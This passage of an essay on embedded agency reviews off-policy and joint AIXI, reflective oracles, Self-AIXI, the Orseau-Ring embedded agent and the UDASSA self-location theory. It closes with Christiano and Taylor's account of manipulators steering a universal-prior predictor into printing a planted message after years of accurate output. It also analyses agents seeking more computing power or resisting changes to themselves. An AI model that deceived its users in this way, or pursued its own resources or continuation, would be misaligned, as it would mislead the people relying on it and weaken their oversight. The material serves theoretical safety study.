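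| Off-policy AIXI | Both programs are right | M is right and C is wrong | About 9,000 to 1 |
| AIXI that accepts its record | Both programs are right | C is right and M is wrong | About 1 to 10^16 |

The version that accepts its record gets worse with every test. It has a record of moving the right arm, and the camera shows the right arm moving, so it becomes more confident that nothing can interfere with its choices.

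Wyeth thinks people may be more like off-policy AIXI. We hear the words we say and see our hands pick things up, but these are percepts. It is less clear that we remember the decisions behind them, and psychologists have predicted some decisions before people knew they had made them. He admits this argument is far from rigorous.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved that off-policy AIXI responds to a hardware fault exactly as AIXI responds to a world that contains the fault. The theorem uses four definitions:

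- μ is the environment. It gives the probability of each string of percepts, given the actions that the machine carries out.
- f is the fault. It gives the probability that the machine carries out action a′ when the agent has chosen a. This probability may depend on earlier percepts and on the actions carried out so far.
- f∘π is the behaviour that results when policy π runs on a machine with the fault.
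- μ_f is an environment with the fault built in. It takes the agent's choice, alters it according to f, and passes the result to μ.

For every string of percepts e_{1:t}, the theorem states that

Σ_{a′} μ^{f∘π_off}(a′, e_{1:t}) = (μ_f)^{π}(a\*(e), e_{1:t}).

The superscript shows which policy is acting, and π_off is the off-policy version. On the left, off-policy AIXI runs on a faulty machine in the ordinary world, and the sum covers every string of actions the machine might have carried out. On the right, AIXI runs on a perfect machine in a world with the fault built in. Both sides give the same probability for any string of percepts, and because percepts include rewards, the expected rewards are also equal.

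Off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so each string of percepts goes with exactly one string of choices, a\*(e). Substituting those choices into the formula for the faulty machine gives the definition of μ_f, which completes the proof.

This argument assumes a deterministic policy, so the designers have to fix a rule for breaking ties. It also assumes that AIXI has a hypothesis for the faulty world, which it does if the fault is computable. Most importantly, it assumes that the fault changes only the action that comes out, while the percept record stays intact and AIXI still calculates every choice correctly. Damage to AIXI's reasoning therefore has to be modeled as damage to its output. A crushed chip, for instance, is modeled as a fault that makes the robot do nothing, whatever AIXI chooses. The theorem doesn't cover a fault that rewrites AIXI's memory of what it has seen.

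The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. AIXI may do badly in the faulty world until it has learned about the fault, and off-policy AIXI will do just as badly.

### From a magnet to an anvil

Wyeth proposes that engineers show AIXI plenty of data about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its chip before giving it powerful motors. The tampering obeys the same physics as everything else. A program that already describes magnets, metal and falling objects therefore needs few extra bits to describe what they do to the chip, so such programs should gain weight. They predict that a falling anvil would permanently corrupt AIXI's actions, perhaps leaving it with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI would then have a strong reason not to drop one.

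The same reasoning applies to the update that scrambles the agent's memory, which earns a reward of 1 immediately but puts ten later rewards of 1 at risk. If AIXI assigns probability p to the update corrupting all its later actions, installing is worth 1 + 10(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10, so AIXI refuses once p exceeds 10%. Tests with magnets could push p above that level for off-policy AIXI, but the version that accepts its record would dismiss them.

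Off-policy AIXI still never believes that its hardware produces its choices. It treats them as coming from outside the world and passing through hardware that can garble them. Wyeth expects AIXI to keep believing that its choices move the arms while the chip is undisturbed, because it knows its recomputed choice with certainty but would find it very hard to predict the chip from physics. When engineers disturb the chip, the physical account predicts better. Wyeth summarises this by saying that the agent believes it has free will exactly when it does. To illustrate the undisturbed case, suppose the choice predicts the arm's movement 99% of the time and a physical model of the chip predicts it 90% of the time. Each round then favours the choice by a factor of 1.1, and 100 rounds favour it by about 14,000.

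The inference from the magnet to the anvil is much less certain than the theorem. It assumes that a theory people can easily state will have a reasonable weight under the universal prior, and that AIXI will adopt it if it predicts well. Bensinger's doubts about which programs are shortest apply here too. But the magnet tests provide better evidence than unplugging cameras, because they let AIXI observe what happens when someone interferes with the chip itself.

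Wyeth admits several other limits. A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, and with more computing power it would recompute its past choices more accurately. It might then mistake its old errors for corruption and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. That would give it a strange reason to seek upgrades. Wyeth could not prove this would happen, because the approximations may not improve steadily.

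One reader pointed out that upgrades are harder to judge than damage. An agent with a rough model of itself can predict what it would do with less computing power, but not what a version ten times smarter would do, especially if that version improved itself again. Wyeth agreed that it was an interesting open question whether this kind of AIXI could pursue more computing power.

Off-policy AIXI also learns about its hardware only from things that affect its performance. It may be unable to suspect that it is a computer just from seeing other computers, although Wyeth couldn't think of a case where this would matter in practice. It also seems unable to reason anthropically, such as by drawing conclusions from the fact that it exists. Wyeth was unsure whether this was a practical problem or only a philosophical one.

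### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct change is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. It applies the universal prior to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, treated as a single string. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the string and uses the programs that still match the string to predict the next percepts.

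The change affects how the agent makes decisions. Suppose two programs have equal weight. Under program G, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, and the reward is always 1. Under program B, it presses left 10% of the time, and the reward is always 0. Ordinary AIXI's programs don't predict actions, so pressing a button gives it no evidence about which program is right, and it expects a reward of 0.5 either way. Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence. Pressing left would raise G's weight to 0.9, and pressing right would lower it to 0.1, so the agent expects a reward of 0.9 from left and 0.1 from right. It therefore presses left, even though its choice of button has no effect on the reward.

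This is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Under *causal decision theory*, only an action's effects count. Joint AIXI's choice looks foolish in this example, but the same reasoning lets two copies of a program cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's predictions in one of the simplest possible worlds, where each percept is a single bit that copies the action. A person would notice this rule within a few rounds, and ordinary AIXI learns it easily. If the copying program takes 10 bits, AIXI's mixture of programs gives the correct string of percepts a probability of roughly 2^(−10) or more, however long the string becomes, which is possible only if its errors die out. But there is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's corresponding probability falls to zero, and it never settles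 on the rule.

The outcome changes if the designers *normalise* the predictor, which means rescaling its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalised joint AIXI learns to predict every computable deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. So the problem without rescaling is that some of the probability keeps going missing, not that the predictor comes to expect the wrong bit. If it gives 0.70 to the right bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, then 0.29 is missing, and rescaling raises the probability of the right bit to about 0.99. If missing probability is read as a chance of death, unnormalised joint AIXI would keep assigning some probability to its own death in a harmless world.

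No one has yet shown whether normalised joint AIXI can learn environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to such environments.

Both results assume that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed this because joint AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its own hypothesis space, so they could find no useful guarantee about what it would do. The assumption strengthens the positive result, since learning succeeds even in the worst case. But the negative result is hard to apply, because no computable process generates the bad sequence of actions, and joint AIXI's own policy might never generate it either. The negative result therefore doesn't settle whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds if it chose its own actions.

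Wyeth and Hutter also define a compromise in which the programs still describe whole histories but gain or lose weight only for their predictions of percepts. This mixture gives every string of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability ordinary AIXI gives it, so it learns the copying world whatever the actions are. They suggest the mixture gives some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory.

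### Reflective oracles

The adversary is needed only because the agent is outside its own hypothesis space. Enlarging the space doesn't usually help, because an agent that considers every program in the larger space is also harder to compute. Letting programs predict themselves also creates a paradox, because a program that could always find out what it was about to do could do the opposite.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, which avoids the paradox. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program prints α greater than p?", where the program can use random bits and consult the oracle itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

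*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for a program that tries to contradict the oracle. The program asks the oracle whether it will print α with a probability above 1/2, then prints β if the answer is yes and α if it is no.

- If its probability of printing α were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never print α.
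- If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always print α.
- The only consistent possibility is exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering by tossing a fair coin.

The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program prints α half the time, prints β 30% of the time and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns α a fixed probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and gives β the rest. The probabilities always sum to 1, so in these worlds death has to appear as an endless run of percepts with no reward.

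Reflective AIXI considers environments that can consult such an oracle, and it consults the same oracle to choose its actions. Its hypotheses therefore have access to everything it needs to find the best action, so one of them can be a world containing a machine that runs reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Because the agent can represent the world it faces, they no longer have to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

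No ordinary computer can be a reflective oracle, but at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a computer can print guesses that converge on the right answers, though nobody can tell how close any guess is. In that sense, reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than researchers have shown ordinary AIXI to be.

However, the rules allow more than one oracle. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether it will print α with a probability above 1/2, then print α if the oracle says yes and β if it says no. Either answer would be correct. There is therefore a family of reflective AIXIs, and Wyeth sees no objective reason to prefer one of them.

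### Agents that expect to meet agents like themselves

Game theorists had faced the same circularity since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn each other's strategies. A player can learn to predict an opponent if the player's beliefs give the opponent's actual strategy some probability, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that set.

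This is easy with a small set. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose every available strategy cooperates until a certain round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is confident that the opponent will stop cooperating in round 10 does best by stopping in round 9, which is another strategy in the set. But players who consider only these strategies know very little about what an opponent might do.

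Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the set. Players who use these best replies and know the rules of a repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. Players who don't know the rules also converge to one if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. The strategies are limit-computable.

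These results improve on a 2016 version of the work, which handled unknown games but did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new results matter for embedded agents mainly because an agent's beliefs about others can now be consistent with those others having beliefs about the agent.

### Agents that predict their own choices

An agent can also be uncertain about itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines Self-AIXI, which has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. While AIXI plans every future action, Self-AIXI chooses only the next one and assumes that its later actions will follow its predictions of itself.

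Suppose Self-AIXI can take a reward of 5 now, or wait for a reward of 10 that it gets only if it acts carefully later. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be careful, the expected reward for waiting is 6, so it waits. At 40%, the expected reward is 4, so it takes the 5. AIXI would always wait, because it plans to be careful. Self-AIXI also treats each choice it makes as evidence about what kind of agent it is, so its predictions of itself improve.

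Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The second, which they call "sensible off-policy", is that one-step improvements don't too often lead the agent into situations where it would do much worse than it could. They conjecture that this second assumption holds outside exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

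Catt and colleagues left open which set of policies would contain Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues use their oracle-based set to build an agent of this kind with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

Self-AIXI can represent the possibility that it will choose badly after an update scrambles its memory, because its hypotheses may include a policy that does so. But it treats its policy and its environment as independent, so if it watches an identical machine install the update and start making mistakes, it learns only about that machine. Convergence to AIXI is also a weak argument for Self-AIXI, since critics object to how AIXI treats its own hardware.

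*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the independence assumption. Its agents consider hypotheses about the whole universe, including their own behaviour. What an agent learns about the world can therefore change its beliefs about itself, and vice versa.

The universal prior gives such an agent a reason to expect that others resemble it. Suppose an agent's program takes 100 bits to describe. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes 200 bits for the agents, while two copies take 100 bits plus perhaps 5 to mark the second as a copy. The universe with copies has a description 95 bits shorter, so its prior weight is 2^95 times greater. The paper proves more generally that the prior always leads the agent to expect some shared information between its own policy and its environment.

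This affects how the agents play. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let s be the probability that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has an expected payoff of s + 3(1 − s), so an agent that reasons evidentially cooperates when s is above 3/4. In standard game theory, defecting is the best choice at any value of s. The paper proves that these agents converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

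The paper uses a construction based on reflective oracles that keeps the agent inside its own hypothesis space without needing an adversary to choose the agent's actions. This also partly answers Bensinger's complaint that two AIXIs could learn nothing about themselves by watching each other. But the main results concern prediction and cooperation. They don't show that an agent would protect its own chip after seeing an anvil crush its twin, although the shared beliefs make that inference possible.

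None of these agents solves the problem of limited computing power. A reflective AIXI completes an unlimited amount of computation before it acts, so a faster processor would not help it. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

### Agents that the world computes

Orseau and Ring had addressed limited computing power in 2012 with a much bigger change. They began with a *space-embedded* agent, which is like the rewritable agents in their earlier work except that the world can alter its memory as well as its code. An outside device still runs it. They pointed out that no such agent can do well in every world, because for any agent there is a world that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1.

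Their *space-time-embedded* agent has no outside device. The world runs the agent's code as part of its own physics, which determines how much thinking the agent can do. The best agent is the initial program π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest value of V(π_1), where

V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) · [γ_t · u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})].

- π_t is the state at time t of the part of the world that holds the agent.
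- π_{<t} is the history of those states before time t, and π_{1:t} also includes the state at time t.
- ρ gives the probability of each new state. It expresses what the designers believe about the world.
- u gives the utility of the history so far, and γ_t sets how much time t counts.

The formula contains no actions or observations. The world computes an agent's "choices" from its initial bits, so the only real choice is the designers' choice of π_1.

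Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The designers fill in a small square, and the agent scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, and suppose the designers think there is an even chance that some will arrive from outside. A bare heart lasts 1,000 steps if no gliders come and 10 if they do, for an average of 505. A heart with a machine that deflects gliders lasts 600 steps either way, because the machine eventually wears it out. The designers should therefore build the machine, since 600 is more than 505.

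This approach would also handle the Heating Up game if ρ described the box and its thermometer correctly. It would then rank a program that won a prize with little computing above one that set off the thermometer. An agent's thinking affects the world, so an agent that predicts the results of its actions must also predict the effects of making those predictions. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by scoring each program from outside. The best program would reason about itself only if that helped.

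Yudkowsky still considered the model basically Cartesian. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with a special tape for the agent, and he objected that the agent and environment remain two distinct things even if the environment can modify the agent. But Orseau and Ring also say that the world uses the agent's tape like any other working memory, with no special interface. After the first step, the boundary may blur or disappear. In the Game of Life, the heart can drift away from its original cells, and the designers can even define π_t to cover the entire world. The objection therefore seems too strong as a criticism of the model's physics. It is a stronger criticism of the scoring, since the designers have to mark out the agent's initial program and decide which part of the world counts towards its utility.

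Wyeth and Hutter criticize the model for a different reason. It seems to them to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The formula ranks initial programs but doesn't show how a good one would learn or why it would work. It could select a program that models its own hardware perfectly, or one that survives because of a lucky reflex.

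Self-reference comes up again when designers try to build such an agent instead of just scoring it. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Fallenstein and Soares on a self-modifying agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their formal-logic model, naive designs run into the familiar problems of trusting a future self. They either put off an important task forever or meet the logical obstacle to relying on a successor that reasons as they do.

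## Locating the observer by description length

Every descendant of AIXI that keeps the universal prior also keeps whatever that prior implies about self-location. Some people think the prior fully answers the question of self-location. A program gets weight only if it prints the agent's data, so a program that computes a universe must also find the agent's sensors in that universe and print what they record.

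A successful program might therefore have two parts. The first computes a world from its laws and starting conditions. The second, the *locator*, picks out a place in that world and turns what happens there into data. On this view the locator is a bridge hypothesis, and the prior already charges for it, because every bit of the locator adds to the length of the program. (For Cai, a bit of bridge would cost exactly as much as a bit of physics.)

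### UDASSA

In the late 1990s, the computer engineer Wei Dai turned this idea into a theory of self-location, called UDASSA, on an internet mailing list. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". The assumption is that people should think of their present *observer-moment*, a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change, as a random draw from all observer-moments. The universal distribution gives the probability of drawing each one.

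Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, considered four ways of setting those odds:

1. Write each observer-moment as a string of bits, and give it the weight that the universal prior gives the string.
2. Feed random bits to a universal machine. An input of l bits that makes the machine print an observer-moment gets a weight of 2^(−l).
3. Give every observer-moment the whole weight of the world that contains it.
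4. Divide each world's weight equally among the observer-moments in it.

Dai discarded the third rule immediately. A very short program that only counts eventually prints every possible string, including a description of every possible observer, and worlds like that would outweigh all others. The fourth rule avoids this, but it fails if a world contains infinitely many observer-moments, and its answers depend on what counts as an observer. The first rule is the core of UDASSA. It and the second rule are less sensitive to that definition, and they agree about what someone is likely to be observing now.

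Hal Finney (1999) explained to the same list, in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, that counting programs do little harm under the first rule. A counting program is short, but pointing to one mind in its output takes a huge amount of information, much as Bensinger's apricot needed ever longer bridges. Finney treated a vat of water the same way. Some subset of its molecular collisions will match the firing of a particular person's neurons, but selecting that subset seems to take a full simulation of the brain, so the water contributes almost nothing to that person's weight. Whether a system is conscious then becomes a question of how much it contributes to a given mind, rather than one with a yes-or-no answer.

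In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney strongly suspects that two-part programs, which first create a universe and then select the observer, contribute most of the weight of observers like us. If so, an observer-moment has a weight of about

Under the description-length approach, an observer-moment has weight 2^(−(w + c)), where w is the number of bits needed to describe the world and c is the number needed to locate the observer-moment in it.

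A rough calculation makes this plausible. The visible universe has about 3 × 10^83 times the volume of a human brain, so it takes about 280 bits to pick out one brain-sized region, and about 60 more to pick out a tenth of a second in its history. The locator needs further bits to read the brain's state from its physics. But describing a moment of experience without computing a world first might take billions of bits.

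### Two worlds and three observers

Suppose there are only two possible worlds and three observers whose experiences have been identical so far. Ann lives in World 1, and Bob and Cat live in World 2. Each is about to open a door, and the wall behind it is green for Ann and Bob but red for Cat.

| Observer | Bits for the world | Bits for the location | Total | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
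| Ann | 10 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 4/9 |
| Bob | 11 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 4/9 |
| Cat | 11 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 1/9 |

Cat's total is 2 bits longer than each of the others', so she gets a quarter of the weight that each of them gets. Someone with these experiences should give World 2 a probability of 5/9, even though its physics takes more bits to describe, and should expect a red wall with probability 1/9.

Dai's other rules give different answers. If every observer gets the whole weight of their world, the probabilities for Ann, Bob and Cat are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If Bob and Cat share the weight of World 2, the probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The chance of a red wall is therefore 1/9, 1/4 or 1/6, depending on the rule.

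### Infinite worlds and uncertain head counts

UDASSA's main attraction is that it still works when there are infinitely many observers. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, pointed out that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many people, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Some positions must count for more than others, and he thought the Big Bang was a natural choice for the preferred position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected that any choice seems equally arbitrary to someone who doesn't know where they are. Dai answered that a preferred position is like a physical constant, which is somewhat arbitrary but has to be part of a complete theory.

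Suppose a world contains infinitely many numbered rooms with an identical person in each. One standard code for whole numbers takes 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. A room with an n-bit code gets weight 2^-n, so the weights are 1/2, then 1/8 each, then 1/32 each, and they add up to 1. The first million or so rooms have all but a millionth of the total weight.

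An infinite world therefore has almost no advantage over a world with a million rooms. Someone who gave every possible person equal weight would be certain of the infinite world before seeing any evidence, and then couldn't work out which room to expect to be in.

UDASSA may also help with *Boltzmann brains*. Some theories of cosmology imply that random fluctuations in a very long-lived universe produce far more brains with our exact experiences than evolution does. If each brain counts equally, a person reading this is almost certainly a fluctuation that is about to fall apart. Under UDASSA, however, picking out one of 2^200 such brains takes about 200 bits, which cuts each brain's weight by a factor of about 2^200 and cancels their advantage in number. Whether evolved brains then get more total weight than fluctuations depends on the rest of each description, which nobody has calculated.

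The number of observers can also be unclear. Imagine a simulated person who runs on a computer with wires two atoms thick. Someone slices the computer lengthwise into two computers with wires one atom thick. It is hard to say at what point one person became two. If locators pick out atoms, the cut changes nothing important, because two equally long descriptions point to the person before it, one for each layer, and there are still two afterwards. The drawback is that a simulated person would have a reason to pay for thicker wires, even though they couldn't notice any difference.

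Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* applies the same reasoning to a simulated brain that runs in encrypted form, with the only key in another galaxy. The computer appears to anyone nearby to be shuffling meaningless strings. But a program that computes the whole universe can find the key and decrypt the simulation, so the simulated person still has some weight, though less than if the simulation were unencrypted, because the locator has to specify two places.

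### Observers who are easy to find

Dai himself gave up UDASSA. In posts from 2007, which he later reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he pointed out that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal prior. Nobody knows what would make one of them the right one.

The choice of machine matters less for ordinary prediction, because switching machines changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, and enough data will outweigh the difference. But Bob and Cat have had the same experiences, so their data can't favour either of them. On a machine that made the description of Cat's location 4 bits shorter and left Bob's unchanged, odds of 4 to 1 against being Cat would become 4 to 1 in favour.

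Even on a single machine, the answer can depend on how locations are coded. Rice shows this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/3 or 1/2 when she wakes.

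UDASSA can produce either answer. If all three awakenings take equally many bits to locate, heads gets 1/3. But the first bit could instead give the result of the coin toss, with a second bit, for the day, needed only after tails. The heads awakening then has a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening has 1/4, so heads gets 1/2. Rice doesn't know which coding is right. UDASSA's ability to produce either answer is therefore not evidence for it.

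The theory also gives more weight to people in places that are easy to describe. Each extra bit in a locator halves a person's weight, so someone near a cosmic landmark could count many times as much as someone further away. Rice mentions a person with a giant arrow pointing at them, and wonders why walking through a park should change the weight of someone's experiences when they feel no more or less real.

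The room code above leads to odd bets. Suppose someone knows that they are in room 1 or room 2, and that an identical person is in the other room. The code gives the rooms weights of 1/2 and 1/8, so each person should give room 1 a probability of 4/5. Each should therefore accept a bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs $3 in room 2, because the expected gain is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. But they both accept, so together they lose $2 every time. The person in room 2 loses $3 despite applying the weights correctly, because the weights favor room 1 for its shorter code.

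A defender can answer that the shortest locator surely has nothing to do with door numbers, and that since nobody knows what it does use, we should treat both rooms alike. That seems right, but then the even odds come from ignorance about the universal prior and would disappear if anyone could calculate it. Unlike a quick Bayesian estimate, which is a rough version of the full calculation, a guess at the shortest locator doesn't approximate any ideal calculation.

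Dai's deeper objection was that people don't need these probabilities to make decisions. He imagined that a mad scientist has uploaded him to a computer and will support his family if he guesses correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of him before he answers. Across the ten possible outcomes there are 100 copies, 91 of them in the outcome where the die landed on 0. The self-selection assumption, with equal weight for each copy, gives that outcome a probability of 0.91. But Dai would still guess that the die did not land on 0, because that guess supports his family in nine outcomes out of ten.

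Commenters on the reprint defended the theory. One noted that the family gets paid once per world, not once per copy, so the figure of 0.91 could be correct without making "0" the better guess. Another noted that specifying one of the copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would bring the probability back to 0.1 under the universal prior. Both replies are reasonable, but the first commenter largely concedes Dai's point that the choice depends on the outcomes it affects rather than on how many copies make it.

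Dai moved on to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy by its effects across all the worlds it considers. The weights of those worlds can then express how much the agent cares about them and no longer have to be objective. This would make UDASSA's preferences coherent, though it would still be hard to defend caring four times as much about the person in room 1. Dai also saw a danger in building UDASSA into an AI, because the AI would keep believing that uncomputable phenomena can't exist, whatever evidence it observed.

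All these calculations assume that the shortest programs consist of a description of a world and a separate locator, which Finney suspected but did not prove. A shorter program might mix the two, for example by reusing the bits that specify the laws of physics as the coordinates of a place. Designers could not extract a bridge hypothesis from such a program, and Cai would again have no way to count its grey tiles.

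Finney added a metaphysical claim that the method doesn't need. In *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), he called Dai's approach fascinating and promising but wasn't sure that a theory of consciousness should depend on multiple universes. His later summary assumes that only information patterns exist. He admits that this seems to suggest a person might be a table or the number 3, and he responds by considering only patterns similar to human minds. But anyone who thinks that some computable process produces their observations can use the universal prior and still believe in ordinary physical objects.

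### Starting from the next observation

UDASSA gives a weight to each observer-moment but has no rule for getting from one to the next. Suppose someone makes a copy of a woman today, and tomorrow makes a copy of the copy. UDASSA assigns weights to all three resulting women, but it doesn't settle whether the woman should have expected to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. Dai set such questions aside in 1998 because nobody can test the answers. People know what they are experiencing and remembering, but they can't collect evidence about whether they will be the one who has some future experience.

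Müller bases his theory on this neglected question. *Algorithmic Idealism* opens with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan his brain, destroying it in the process, and then run a simulation of him. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a former physicist, calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being here now and that a computer will be running a simulation later.

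Running the procedure on thousands of patients wouldn't help because, as *Algorithmic Idealism* points out, every simulated person would report having just woken up, whether the original patient's experience had continued or a copy with false memories had replaced him. Müller thinks we shouldn't dismiss the question for that reason, since people may face this choice within a century or so and would have no guidance.

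Müller finds support in quantum theory, which in practice gives probabilities for what an observer will see. In a thought experiment by Bong and colleagues, four observers measure parts of a shared quantum system, and two of them treat the other two as part of what they measure. If the measurements produce certain statistics, no single set of joint probabilities can cover what all four observe unless physicists give up principles such as locality. Müller concludes that observers can't always work out what to expect by first listing the facts of the world and then finding themselves among them.

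Müller's alternative is to assume that universal induction would in principle work in every situation, including ones that no outsider can check. His theory starts with an observer's present state and gives probabilities for what comes next, without assuming an external world. He argues that observers will typically see what they would see in a world with simple probabilistic laws. A likely reason is that short programs have most of the weight in the universal prior, and a short program can produce a long, orderly series of observations by computing a lawful world. UDASSA as Finney describes it treats people as patterns produced by a program that makes a universe, whereas Müller treats the universe as an approximate description of what people should expect to see.

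Müller concludes that people should never bet on being Boltzmann brains, however many exist, and that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the lives of those inside. His theory also gives probabilities for what an AI should expect when someone copies it, and for whether the patient will wake up. The patient's chances depend on the structure of the information in his mind and in the simulation.

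Müller argues that the theory makes both public and private predictions, so its success with the public ones is evidence for the private ones. He also thinks it is arguably the simplest way to extend ordinary scientific reasoning to copies, simulations and Boltzmann brains. The case for the theory depends mostly on this second argument, because many rules agree with ordinary science and differ only about such cases, so ordinary evidence can't distinguish between them.

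The theory answers the common complaint that views beginning with the observer leave the order of the external world unexplained. It is less helpful to someone designing a Friendly optimisation process, because such a process has to affect other people, and the designer would have to identify those people from predictions about the process's own observations.

### Predictions that someone else has written

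Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior has a more practical fault: outsiders could use it to manipulate people. Jessica Taylor develops his argument in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her example is a person who will think about a problem for a year in a sealed room and then write down an answer. Other people feed sensor data to a predictor that uses the universal prior to predict the answer, and they plan to act on the prediction.

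The manipulation could work as follows:

1. One short program computes a simple universe, quite unlike ours, in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. These beings work out that somewhere people are using a universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They choose a conspicuous place in their own universe, which a short locator can find. There they write the data that the predictor will have received, followed by a message that would serve their purposes.
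4. The program that computes their universe and reads from that place has matched all the data so far, so it keeps its weight, and the predictor may print the message.

The beings could write accurate data for years, so past accuracy would not expose them. The real answer would eventually rule out their program, but only after people had acted on the false one.

This program would matter only if it were not much longer than the honest one. Suppose the honest program uses 100 bits for our physics and 60 to locate the sensor, for a total of 160. The other program uses 90 bits for the beings' universe and 10 for the conspicuous place. The beings don't know which predictor they are dealing with, but they care only about those that people will use for important decisions. If there are 2^30 of these and the beings write a separate string for each, their program needs another 30 bits to specify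 which string to read. Its total is then 130 bits, 30 fewer than the honest program, so its starting weight is 2^30 (about a billion) times as large.

The difference comes from the locator. The honest program needs 60 bits to pick the sensor out of every place in the universe, while the beings consider only places where something is at stake. Taylor calls their shortcut an "anthropic update" and notes that Solomonoff induction can't make it. She adds that a certain kind of neural network, when large enough to simulate a small universe, has the same problem.

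The numbers in this example are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument also depends on simple universes producing beings who want to influence strangers and can guess which universal machine the strangers use. No practical predictor could run such a universe from its beginning. But if Solomonoff induction is the standard for judging practical predictors, it matters that a perfect predictor might output a message from manipulators.

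Naturalized induction might remove the advantage. A predictor that represented itself as a physical machine that people were using for an important decision could also make the anthropic update. If the update shortened the honest locator from 60 bits to 30, both programs would be 130 bits long.

Taylor's next objection is that manipulators could build predictors too. Suppose alien civilisations in our universe guess what data the predictor on Earth will receive. They build 999 naturalized predictors, feed them the same data and follow it with a message. A predictor that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 will assign 99.9% probability to the aliens' message. Ruling out simulations doesn't solve this, because the aliens could use real planets. Taylor imagines "zoo" Earths, physically similar to the original, where nanobots influence what the person in the sealed room writes.

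She considers weighting each predictor by its importance, meaning how much of the universe its users' decisions will affect. If the natural Earth will influence a million units of the universe and each of the 999 zoos will influence one, the natural Earth gets 1,000,000/1,000,999 of the weight, or 99.9%, which again favors the honest prediction.

But someone has to decide what counts as important before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the measure is volume, the aliens can give every zoo access to a million units of empty space, and the natural Earth's share falls back to 0.1%. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

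A commenter on her post thought nobody needed to write the measure by hand, because an agent that cares about the right things will act as if it is on the natural Earth, where its choices matter most. But designers would probably have the agent learn what to care about by predicting a human teacher, and the aliens could corrupt those predictions too, so the commenter accepted that this only moves the problem.

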